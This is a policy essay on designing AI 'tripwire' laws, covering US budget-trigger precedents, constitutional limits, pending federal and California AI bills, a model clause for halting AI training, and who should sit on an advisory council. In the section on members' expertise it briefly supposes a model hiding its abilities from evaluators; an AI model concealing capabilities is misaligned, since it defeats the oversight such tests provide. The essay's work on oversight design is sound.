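LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a standing ban on some of the government's own uses of AI. Congress would prohibit the executive branch from using AI for a list of "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. The president could then propose a particular system and describe its safeguards, users and test results. If Congress agreed, it would pass an ordinary law that allowed that system and left the ban in place for all others. Narrow AI systems would be exempt from the start. Development and testing would also be exempt, because agencies could not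 otherwise produce systems for Congress to approve. Officials who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

The proposal does not cover private AI development, but lawmakers could borrow its structure. They could ban companies from letting AI run AI research without human approval until Congress passes a law that allows it. LawAI objects that a gridlocked Congress might block useful systems. LawAI wants Congress to have its own office of AI experts, but admits that this is unlikely to end the gridlock.

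The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Sen. Sanders describes a bill that would prohibit superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. The agency could end the pause by setting those rules, but only Congress could lift the prohibition.

The choice of form matters most when politicians disagree. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have a 70% chance of supporting a response, independently of one another. A response that needs a new law then has a 34% chance of passing (0.7³). If the response is already law, its opponents need all three to support repeal, and at 30% each the chance of that is less than 3%. In practice the three decisions are not independent, because members of a party tend to act together, but a response that is already law would still have the advantage. So would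 a ban that had outlived its purpose, which would probably survive even if each of the three had a 70% chance of wanting to lift it.

### Three budget triggers

Congress has tried several of these forms on its own spending, with poor results.

The Medicare funding warning required the president to send Congress a bill and Congress to consider it under special fast procedures. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, gets part of its money from payroll taxes and premiums and the rest mostly from general taxation. Under a 2003 law, the programme's trustees forecast each year whether general taxation would have to cover more than 45% of its spending within seven years. They issued the warning if they predicted this in two consecutive reports.

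The trustees issued the first warning in 2007, and President George W. Bush sent a bill in February 2008. That July the House voted to suspend the fast procedures for the rest of its term, and in January 2009 it did so again for the next two years. Congress never passed Bush's bill, so the warning produced no legislation even though it was accurate and on time. The trustees kept issuing warnings, but the Obama administration treated the duty to propose a bill as advisory, because the Constitution lets the president judge which measures to recommend.

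The share of Medicare spending funded by general taxation was also a questionable indicator. The 2003 law that set the 45% line created a prescription drug benefit funded mostly by general taxation, which pushed Medicare towards that line. The share is a poor measure of whether the country can afford the programme, so members of Congress who wanted to ignore the warning had a respectable reason.

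The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 was a trigger law. It limited the federal deficit each year, and the limit fell from $172 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. Each year the budget offices of the White House and Congress forecast the deficit and reported to the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office. The Comptroller General reviewed the figures and calculated any spending cuts required, and the president had to order exactly those cuts. From 1987, a forecast more than $10 billion over the limit triggered cuts.

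Representative Mike Synar sued within hours of the signing, and the Supreme Court ruled less than seven months later. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), it held that the Comptroller General could not decide on the cuts, because carrying out a law is the executive's job and Congress could remove the Comptroller General from office. The drafters had included a fallback that let Congress vote on the cuts itself if the courts ruled this way. Congress confirmed $11.7 billion of cuts that had already begun, and in 1987 it gave the decision to the White House budget office.

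Like the original procedure, the deficit limits did not last. The 1987 law raised them and postponed the target date for a balanced budget to 1993. Because the trigger depended on a forecast, officials could avoid cuts by making optimistic assumptions, and Congress could shift spending between fiscal years, as it did with a military payday. In 1990 the law would have required about $85 billion of cuts, but Congress replaced the system instead. The deficit that year was $221 billion, the same as in 1986, although the original limit for 1990 had been $36 billion.

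The Independent Payment Advisory Board was meant to take decisions about Medicare savings away from Congress. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 provided for 15 members, whom the president would appoint with the Senate's consent. If Medicare's chief actuary forecast that spending per person would grow faster than a target, the board had to propose savings. The health secretary would carry out the proposal unless Congress passed other savings of the same size or voted by a large majority to stop it. If the board made no proposal, the secretary had to write one.

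President Obama never nominated anyone to the board, and the Republican leaders in Congress refused to suggest members. Medicare spending grew slowly for several years, so the actuary never declared that it had exceeded the target. Congress abolished the board in February 2018, before it had met. The secretary could have made the cuts without the board, but because the board had no members, it had no record of good work for anyone to defend.

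Automatic triggers sometimes work. Under a 2011 law, broad spending cuts took effect in March 2013 after a congressional committee failed to agree on savings. Congress relaxed the cuts before the end of that year.

These cases are imperfect evidence about AI. Congress was restraining itself, and the cuts would have hurt programmes with millions of beneficiaries, whereas an AI tripwire would restrain a handful of companies. Voters may be less eager for its repeal, though the companies would have plenty of money for lobbying. Still, the budget record suggests that Congress is most likely to cancel the harshest automatic response, so a trigger law should start with responses that legislators can tolerate when the tripwire is crossed. The record also suggests appointing the certifier when the law passes, not after a crossing, and naming an official who must act if the certifier does not.

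### Constitutional limits in the United States

Congress may pass a law whose effect depends on a fact that someone finds later. The Supreme Court accepted this in *The Brig Aurora* (1813). Under an act of 1810, if either Britain or France stopped interfering with American shipping, the president would announce it. Trade restrictions would then return against the other country unless it also stopped within three months. President Madison announced that France had stopped. The restrictions returned against Britain, and the government seized the *Aurora*'s British cargo. The Court saw no reason why Congress could not revive a law conditionally.

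Madison based his certification on a letter from Napoleon's foreign minister, and it proved badly wrong, as France went on seizing American ships. He had accepted the word of the party with the most to gain from the finding. An AI certifier that relied on a developer's own tests would be making the same mistake.

The power to make the finding must have limits. Since 1928 the Court has required Congress to give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow. It struck down two statutes on this ground in 1935 but rejected another such challenge in June 2025. Some justices want a stricter rule, but three of them accepted in a dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019) that Congress may write a rule for private conduct and let its application depend on facts that the executive finds. A tripwire with a precise trigger condition fits that description well, and much better than a power to halt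 any model that an official considers too dangerous. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court also required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency uses a power of great economic and political significance. If lawmakers want an agency to be able to stop a training run, the statute has to grant that power explicitly.

Under *Bowsher*, neither the Government Accountability Office nor an office inside Congress like the one LawAI proposes can certify a crossing in a way that binds companies, though both can give advice. Anyone with significant authority under federal law must be appointed by the president with the Senate's consent or, for more junior officers, by the president alone, a court or the head of a department. The Court applied this rule in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) to election commissioners, some of whom congressional leaders had chosen. An expert panel that can force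 an agency to decide may have significant authority, so it is safest for a department head to appoint its members.

The certifier cannot be fully independent of the president either. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court held that the president must be able to dismiss the single director of a powerful agency. The Constitution therefore leaves a certifier exposed to some political pressure, and the statute has to compensate partly through deadlines, published reasons and a default response if the certifier stays silent.

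Triggering an American law on the findings of a group of national institutes could also raise a constitutional problem. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions countries had taken together under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, were not binding law in American courts. Part of its reasoning was that letting an international body make domestic law would raise serious constitutional doubts. An American tripwire could use the institutes' results as evidence, but an American official should make the finding.

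A US tripwire law cannot let the House or Senate cancel a halt by resolution. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the immigration service had allowed Jagdish Chadha to stay in the country after his visa expired, and the House overruled it under a statute that let either chamber do so. The Supreme Court held that this veto was legislation, which has to pass both chambers and go to the president. In the United States, the recorded vote suggested earlier for raising a tripwire quickly would also have to be enacted as a law.

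Because of *Chadha*, it matters a great deal whether a halt on AI training continues or expires by default. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two chambers of Congress end a presidential emergency by voting together. After *Chadha*, they needed the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. A halt on AI training would be just as hard for Congress to end if it lasted until someone stopped it. If it expired unless Congress extended it, the president could not prolong it alone.

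Finally, one Congress cannot bind the next. A later statute can repeal any earlier one, and each chamber sets its own procedures, so a majority can end expedited votes whenever it wants. The Affordable Care Act tried to protect the payment board by allowing repeal only through a resolution passed by three-fifths of each chamber during 2017. Congress missed that deadline, then abolished the board in 2018 through an ordinary budget law that 240 of the House's 435 members supported, less than three-fifths.

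Lawmakers can make repeal visible and get legal doubts settled early. Synar's case moved quickly because the 1985 act provided for a fast hearing and because union members were already losing benefit increases. By contrast, in 2014 an appeals court dismissed a challenge to the payment board as premature because the board had done nothing. If a tripwire law imposes testing duties from its first day, developers can challenge those duties, and courts can rule on at least part of the law before the tripwire is crossed.

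The European Union has fewer of these difficulties. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the compute threshold for high-impact models by a *delegated act*, a rule it makes using power delegated by the legislature. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block the change by objecting within three months, a period that either can extend by three more. This is close to the veto that *Chadha* forbids in the United States. It lets the EU update a threshold within months while the legislature keeps a check on the Commission. But delegated acts can change only the less essential parts of a law, so a response that the AI Act does not already allow would still need new legislation.

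### What the current proposals allow

By December 2026 Congress had three main bills on the most advanced AI: the MONITOR Act, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would instead give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security.

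| Proposal | What sets off the power | Who decides | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A plan to release an advanced model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Refusal of approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | "Serious and immediate danger", or a release that seems unacceptably dangerous | Commerce Secretary | An emergency halt, or a block on release |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Suspension or limits on training and deployment |
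| AI Kill Switch Act | A system that could cause catastrophic harm | Homeland Security | Slowing, limits on access, suspension or shutdown |
| California's recommendations | "An emergency" | The state | Immediate shutdown |

Most of these are powers that an official may use after a finding. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, is closer to a standing ban that a regulator can lift for individual models. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Approval before release does not cover models that a company uses only internally, which is a serious gap for automated research. Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators inside the companies would also test models before internal use.

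The SAFE draft is also the only one of the three bills that directly addresses the pace of AI research. It would allow CAISI to require developers to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a stated level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. As they describe it, the draft leaves open when CAISI would use this power, but the provision could become a good tripwire if Congress or CAISI set a level in advance.

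The main problem is timing. The government could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. At the current pace, a model with a time horizon of 27 hours would by then have successors with time horizons of about 860 hours. Until the other measures took effect, the government would have few of the tests it could use to decide when to issue an emergency order.

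The FRONTIER Act of July came closest to defining its emergency, setting a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion of property damage. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) states that an independent auditor who found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary would consult the bill's new oversight office about any order, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong. Hashim and colleagues find no binding federal safety standards in the revised bill, which leaves more to the Secretary's judgement.

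The thresholds of fifty people and $1 billion define how severe the danger must be, but how soon it must be expected depends on the meaning of "imminent". Suppose tests show that a model could guide a novice through making a virus, but nobody is known to be trying. One official could call the risk imminent because anyone might try tomorrow, and another could disagree because no attack is under way. Officials could disagree in the same way about the SAFE sponsors' phrase, "serious and immediate danger".

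American mining law defines imminent danger better. A federal inspector can close a strip mine at once if its condition could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm to people outside it "before such condition, practice, or violation can be abated". Imminence therefore depends on how long the repair takes, as in the lead-time calculation. This test carries over easily to AI, where a danger is imminent if it could arrive before slower measures could prevent it. The Supreme Court upheld these closures in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), even though the mine owner gets a hearing only afterwards, because the statute set clear standards and provided for quick review.

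The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, seems to leave more to officials' judgment. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), which drew on the bill's text, reports that Homeland Security could act against models that the government "deems too dangerous". The department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, but this doesn't give either of them a veto. The bill's strength is the range of orders it allows, because an official who can slow a model down or limit its users is less likely to hesitate than one who can only shut it off.

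*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would generally cover systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Companies would have to keep the technical means to stop a model and preserve its weights and activity records after an incident. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum daily fine is more than 14 days' revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in $137 million a day and might choose to pay. A penalty set as a share of revenue would deter both. According to PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, the July FRONTIER Act has a lower maximum fine of $10 million but also includes possible criminal liability. Executives may fear that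 more than a fine.

The sponsors have explained who can stop a model much more clearly than when it can start again. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE sponsors promise due process but give no time limit for an emergency order. The account from Lieu's office mentions neither a time limit nor an appeal. Companies can usually challenge a federal agency's final decision in court even if a statute creates no special appeal, but an ordinary lawsuit can take many months. An order with no end date stays in force until the official lifts it or a judge intervenes.

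A tripwire law can also make a dangerous release harder to prevent if its narrow new power replaces broader existing ones. Anthropic's draft bill, whose leaked text *Politico* published in October 2026, shows this danger. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that the bill would apply only with 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage at stake, and would effectively leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. A tripwire law should therefore state that existing powers remain.

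### California's recommendations

California's Government Operations Agency wrote the state's recommendations after consulting its Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names them:

- Jason Goldman, who led product work at Google and Twitter in their early years and later became the White House's first chief digital officer;
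- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI alignment and the design of legal systems;
- Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, a former acting director of the White House science office;
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

The recommendations would let the state set basic safety standards, require independent checks at every stage of development and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The governor's summary does not explain what counts as an emergency. An emergency office's involvement may help, since such offices are used to deciding when ordinary procedures are too slow. The legislature still has to turn the recommendations into law, and that is the time to add a definition, a time limit and a right of appeal.

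California also wants the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which its governor describes as a model designing its successor "without human input". Read strictly, that description would let a company avoid the cap by having staff approve each step, as it could with the Beijing red line on self-improvement. The cap would work better if it depended on how fast models improve, as in the clause drafted earlier for automated research.

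### A model clause

The following clause attaches a response to that tripwire, using its definitions of a covered model and a crossing. It combines a trigger law for the less burdensome duties, a power for an official to order the halt, and an expedited vote for anything longer. The time periods are suggestions.

> 1. Scope. This section applies to any developer that may have crossed the tripwire for automated AI research, and to all its covered models, including those it uses only internally. The Certifier is the Director of CAISI, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints and may dismiss.
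>
> 2. Finding. Within 30 days of receiving test results at or above the tripwire's level, the Certifier shall publish a finding with reasons. Paragraph 3 applies unless the developer's evidence rules out a crossing. If the Certifier misses the deadline, paragraph 3 applies until the Certifier decides.
>
> 3. Automatic duties. For 12 months, the developer shall submit its best models for testing every month, keep complete records of research done by AI, and carry out a security plan that the Certifier approved before the crossing. The Certifier may renew these duties after a new finding.
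>
> 4. Halt. The Secretary may order the developer to suspend the training or use of a covered model if the Secretary finds that a crossing is more likely than not, and that the model could reasonably be expected to contribute to a catastrophe before the duties in paragraph 3 could prevent it. "Catastrophe" means a single incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. The order shall go no further than the danger requires, and shall state what the developer must do to end the order.
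>
> 5. Duration. An order lasts 60 days, and the Secretary may renew it once. It then ends unless Congress has passed a law to extend it. The Secretary may issue another order only on new evidence.
>
> 6. Vote. Within 45 days after an order is issued, each chamber of Congress shall vote on a bill to extend it.
>
> 7. Appeal. The developer may ask for a hearing before an official who took no part in the order and who shall decide within 10 days. The developer may then appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, which shall aim to rule within 30 days. The order stays in force unless the official or the court suspends it.
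>
> 8. Expiry. The power in paragraph 4 expires three years after this Act takes effect. Orders already in force continue until their own end dates.
>
> 9. Other laws. This section does not limit any other federal power or any stronger state law. If a court strikes down one paragraph, the others remain in force.

Unlike the halt power, the testing duties do not expire, because Congress sometimes lets useful laws lapse by accident. In July 2023 a federal programme to protect dangerous chemical plants from terrorists ended when the Senate failed to renew it in time. If the testing duties lapsed in the same way, the government could not tell when a tripwire had been crossed. The duties still need the annual review of levels recommended earlier.

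Paragraph 5 is the most debatable because it lets training resume after 120 days if Congress is deadlocked, even if the danger is real. Lawmakers who fear that outcome more than an unjustified halt could reverse the default and keep the order in force until the developer meets its conditions. That would give one official, whom the president can dismiss, open-ended power over a company, and *Chadha* would make it very hard for Congress to take that power back. The 120-day limit gives the Secretary a strong reason to collect evidence that could persuade Congress before it expires.

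The length of a halt also matters to the halted company, because at the current pace the time horizons of its rivals' models would slightly more than double in 120 days. A developer that expects to be the only one halted has a strong reason to fight the finding or hide the evidence, so the Certifier should test the other leading developers as soon as one of them crosses the tripwire.

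## Who should sit on the advisory council

The model clause gives Congress 45 days to vote on extending a halt, but few members could write the law that should follow. An advisory council, separate from the certifier, could draft that law in advance and revise it after a tripwire is crossed. Because the council would only advise, the constitutional rules on appointing federal officers should not apply to it. Congress can therefore decide who sits on the council and who chooses its members.

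### What kind of body

A scientific panel is good at establishing facts. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026 without any policy recommendations. According to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" it. His concern is a good reason to keep some scientists out of policy, but it also means that a purely scientific panel cannot do this council's job of recommending laws.

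A council of affected groups can find out early whom a law would hurt. The EU has one, called the Advisory Forum, alongside its scientific panel. Its members come from universities, civil society and industry, including small companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) puts the membership at 174. A group that large can comment on a bill but could hardly draft one in 45 days.

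A bipartisan commission can negotiate as well as advise. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026), recently senior counselor for technology to the US Commerce Secretary, argues that Congress should set one up quickly and require its first report within six months. Its members would include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and the private sector, including AI developers. It would advise on the government's role, companies' duties, how to share information about risks, and agreements with other countries, including China.

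Baird's main precedent is the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. In April 2002 the Markle Foundation, which she then led, convened a task force that took less than six months to draw up a plan for sharing intelligence. The official 9/11 Commission later adopted the task force's recommendations, and Congress put them into law. This shows that outsiders can work fast and that Congress sometimes acts on their advice. However, Congress was responding to an attack that had already happened, whereas a tripwire is meant to work before a catastrophe. Commissions also usually close after they report, and tripwires need a review at least once a year, so a commission would be better suited to planning the first tripwire law than to keeping it up to date.

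Including committee leaders would help get a bill passed, but legislators have conflicts of interest too. Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* (2026) reports that the news site Sludge found that about one in five members of Congress had household investments in AI companies or their suppliers. If a commission included four randomly chosen members of Congress, there would be a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that at least one had such investments.

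An executive agency has staff, has access to secrets and can start at once. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October 2026 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) that the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess the risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

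However, the president can redirect or neglect an agency. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said the government had asked CAISI to report informally to a White House office. CAISI, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Its weak position is another reason to keep certifying separate from recommending law, although some people think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

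### California's annual recommendation

California has given a narrow version of the council's job to an ordinary agency. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine whom the law covers. The first report to the legislature is due by 1 January 2027.

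The California Department of Technology must consider input from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. It accepted comments through an online form until June 2026 and said it would publish them under the senders' names. Publishing the comments makes lobbying visible, but it also discourages companies from disclosing confidential information, which the department told them on the form to leave out.

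The department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training a model, and that outsiders can verify. All three requirements favour compute thresholds over test results, because nobody can test a model before it is trained. They are sensible for deciding whom to regulate but would be poor instructions for a council that has to recommend tripwires based on dangerous capabilities.

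The department cannot change the definitions itself either. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the state's attorney general change them by regulation, but the final law leaves every change to the legislature. This keeps elected politicians responsible but makes updates slower.

### An office for Congress

An office inside the legislature would depend less on the president. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that policies which rely on a cooperative president are brittle. President Trump, for example, revoked President Biden's AI order in his first week. Congress had its own advisory office, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work. The essay argues for restoring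 or reinventing the office because Congress now depends on lobbyists, the executive branch and a small number of outside experts whose independence varies.

Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* calls the Office of Technology Assessment the most obvious missing piece in Congress's support system, but attempts to revive it have failed for decades. CSRL's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* records that the House included $6 million for the office in a draft budget for 2020, but the Senate removed the money. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025).

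Two bills drafted by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology offer other ways to get this expertise. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would make permanent the existing technology assessment office within the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The second seems easier, because the office already has staff and Congress would only have to protect and expand it.

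An office of analysts is good at setting out options, but it has little authority to settle a dispute between, say, a biosecurity expert and a trade union. The old office's major studies also often took more than a year, which is too slow for a tripwire law. Congress should probably create a small standing council instead, let several people appoint its members, and have the GAO's technology office do its research. A council that small could draft a bill, and its varied membership would help it notice whom the bill would harm.

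### Three existing bodies

The three bodies below do different jobs, and none is a perfect model for the council.

| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel | California working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 60 | 40 | 3 co-leads and 20 other contributors |
| Appointment | European Commission, after an open call | UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Governor Newsom asked the co-leads |
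| Term | Two years, renewable | Three years | One report, finished in nine months |
| Main safeguard | No job or compromising contract with an AI provider | Disclosure of interests | Contributors acted in their own capacity |
| Product | Advice on enforcing the AI Act | Assessments without policy recommendations | Policy principles, with no position on particular bills |

The EU's panel has the strictest rules on conflicts of interest. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider during their term or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest, their own or a close relative's, that might reasonably seem to compromise them, and the European Commission publishes the declarations. It can dismiss members who break the rules and replace them from a reserve list of qualified applicants.

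The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required candidates to have a PhD or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas: model evaluation, risk assessment, technical safeguards, misuse, cyberattacks, the security of AI companies, dangers that emerge from models' own behaviour, and the measurement of compute. It includes economic analysis and fundamental rights as parts of evaluation, but does not mention legislative drafting. That omission makes sense for a panel that helps to enforce an existing law, but it means a legislature could not simply copy the panel.

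At least four-fifths of the members must come from EU countries or three associated countries, with no more than three from any one of these countries. The European Commission appointed 11 people from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. Most members work at universities. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, and in October 2026 they held a special meeting on loss of control and self-improving AI.

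The panel's ban covers only current ties, so Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, could join in 2026. A five-year cooling-off period would have excluded him, even though he knows how an AI company works and has often criticised the industry since leaving.

The UN's panel relies on disclosure instead. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members to keep disclosing them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The UN's *Panel Members* lists employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank as full members.

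Disclosing a conflict of interest does not settle what should be done about it. When the UN General Assembly appointed its artificial intelligence panel in February 2026, Ukraine's delegate objected that the Russian nominee had a potential conflict because of links with a state-owned bank and other institutions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that delegates approved the whole list in a single vote, 117 to 2. The United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach. Separate votes would have let countries reject one candidate without opposing the other 39, though they could also have encouraged governments to trade votes.

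California's group was much less formal. In September 2024 Governor Newsom asked three people to prepare a report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists 20 other contributors, all from the same three institutions, and 24 people who reviewed a draft. This arrangement probably made the work faster, but it gave three institutions a great deal of influence over the advice the state received.

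The report describes its contributors as independent scholars who did not speak for their institutions, which is a weaker assurance than the EU's rules give. A strict version of the EU's ban would probably have excluded Li, because she was also running World Labs, an AI company she had co-founded.

Independent experts are also scarcer than these long lists suggest. Brundage, Bengio and Markus Anderljung, three of California's 24 reviewers, now sit on the EU's panel. Bengio co-chairs the UN's panel as well. If the same few people advise every government, they may repeat one another's mistakes.

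### What members need to know

The council needs AI evaluators to explain what a test result means and how a model might have hidden its ability. It also needs experts in the danger each tripwire covers, so these seats should change with the tripwire. A virologist knows which steps in making a virus are hard, but has no special insight into AI that does AI research. Expertise in the danger is not enough by itself, since virologists did worst at predicting the results of the laboratory trial with novices.

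A lawyer who drafts legislation can tell the others which of their ideas a court would enforce. An economist can estimate the cost of a false alarm, which is needed to choose a standard of proof. The council also needs a security expert because many responses involve protecting model weights from spies. A civil liberties expert should ask, for example, whether monitoring data centres would expose the private work of ordinary customers.

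People who could be harmed by the council's decisions know things that the experts do not. A hospital administrator can say what would happen if a model became unavailable overnight, as two did in June 2026. Workers can explain which jobs depend on a product. An emergency planner represents the people who would be harmed if the council did too little.

### Should AI companies have seats?

Companies know things about their unreleased models that outsiders don't. Their engineers can explain whether a safeguard would take a week or a year to build, and a council that ignored them might recommend safeguards that can't be built. Companies may also accept a rule more readily if they helped to write it.

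A halt could cost an AI company billions of dollars, and employees often own shares, so council members who work there would have a reason to oppose it. If the halt applies to only one developer, its rivals benefit, and their employees have a reason to recommend extending it. A member from one company might also learn another's secrets.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress until 2021, had executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle among its 15 full members. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Congress adopted many of the commission's proposals, so the members' experience and connections evidently helped. The commission also recommended spending far more public money on AI research, which might have benefited those companies. Many academics wanted the same thing, so the recommendation doesn't prove bias,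 but it was hard for outsiders to tell whether the members were biased.

The best evidence on advisers with conflicts of interest comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose committees vote on whether to recommend new drugs. In a 2006 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings and found that at least one voter disclosed a conflict at 73% of them. Removing the conflicted voters would have made most votes on particular drugs less favourable but would not have changed which side had the majority.

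In 2014 the health economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15 years of votes by FDA advisory committees and found that members' bias depended on the kind of tie they had to drug companies. A typical member had a 52% chance of voting for a company's drug. The chance was 63% for members with financial ties only to that company, and 84% for those who served on its advisory board and no other company's. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias.

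We should be careful about applying these findings to AI. The studies cannot fully separate the effect of money from the possibility that companies hire people who already agree with them. Ties to several companies may cancel out in a vote on whether to approve one company's drug, but they probably would not in a vote on a law that restrains every AI developer. The studies also suggest that a few members with conflicts of interest rarely decide a lopsided vote, but votes on AI legislation may well be close.

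A small bloc can have a lot of influence in a close vote. Suppose a 13-member council decides by simple majority, two members from AI companies always vote together, and the other 11 are each equally likely to vote either way. The two company members decide the result whenever five or six of the others vote yes, which happens 45% of the time. Each of the other members decides it only about 21% of the time. Real members don't vote at random, and the companies would have less power whenever the others agreed, but the others are least likely to agree on the hardest questions.

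Hearing companies only as witnesses avoids this problem. The EU's panel can hold hearings with companies, and it publishes the conclusions. The European Food Safety Authority also restricts industry employees and investors, as its *Trusted science* explains. But a company can prepare its testimony and leave before the council discusses it, so members may not discover a practical problem until the draft is finished.

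Non-voting membership is a reasonable compromise. FDA drug committees have traditionally included an industry representative who joins the discussion but cannot vote. In April 2025 the agency said it would limit such appointments where the law allowed, so even this arrangement is controversial. On an AI council, non-voting members could comment on drafts but should leave when the others discuss a particular company's secrets or decide on their final recommendation.

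Cooling-off periods reduce former employees' conflicts of interest, but long ones leave the council with outdated knowledge. At the current pace, time horizons grow about a hundredfold in two years, so someone who left a company two years ago has never worked with anything like its present models. One year seems long enough for voting members if they also sell their shares, since they would otherwise keep a financial interest in the company. Non-voting members can supply more recent knowledge.

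Members should also agree not to take money from an AI developer for two years after they leave the council. A 2018 investigation by the journal *Science* found that, of 107 doctors who had served on FDA committees, 40 later received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of drugs their committees had backed, or from competitors. Such payments may be entirely innocent, but an adviser who hopes for one has a reason to please the companies that might offer it.

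### The same test for campaigners

Employees of advocacy groups can also gain or lose from the council's advice. A group that campaigns for a pause may attract more donations if the council recommends one, and its staff would find it hard to vote against the position their employer exists to promote. The same is true of a group that campaigns against regulation.

The EU's declaration form treats ties to non-profit organisations and businesses similarly, covering jobs, advisory roles and research support from either over the past five years. It is right to cover both, partly because advocacy and industry money can be hard to separate. In a 2017 study of 104 large American patient groups, Matthew McCoy and colleagues found that at least 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. Some people who propose AI safeguards also have financial ties to AI companies. Karnofsky, for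 example, disclosed such ties.

The same test can give different results for different people. A company employee whose shares would lose half their value after a halt has more at stake than a professor with a small foundation grant. If the council excluded everyone who had ever taken money from a company or a safety foundation, few experienced evaluators would remain. The council should instead exclude current employees of developers and campaign groups from voting, and let people with past grants serve if they disclose them.

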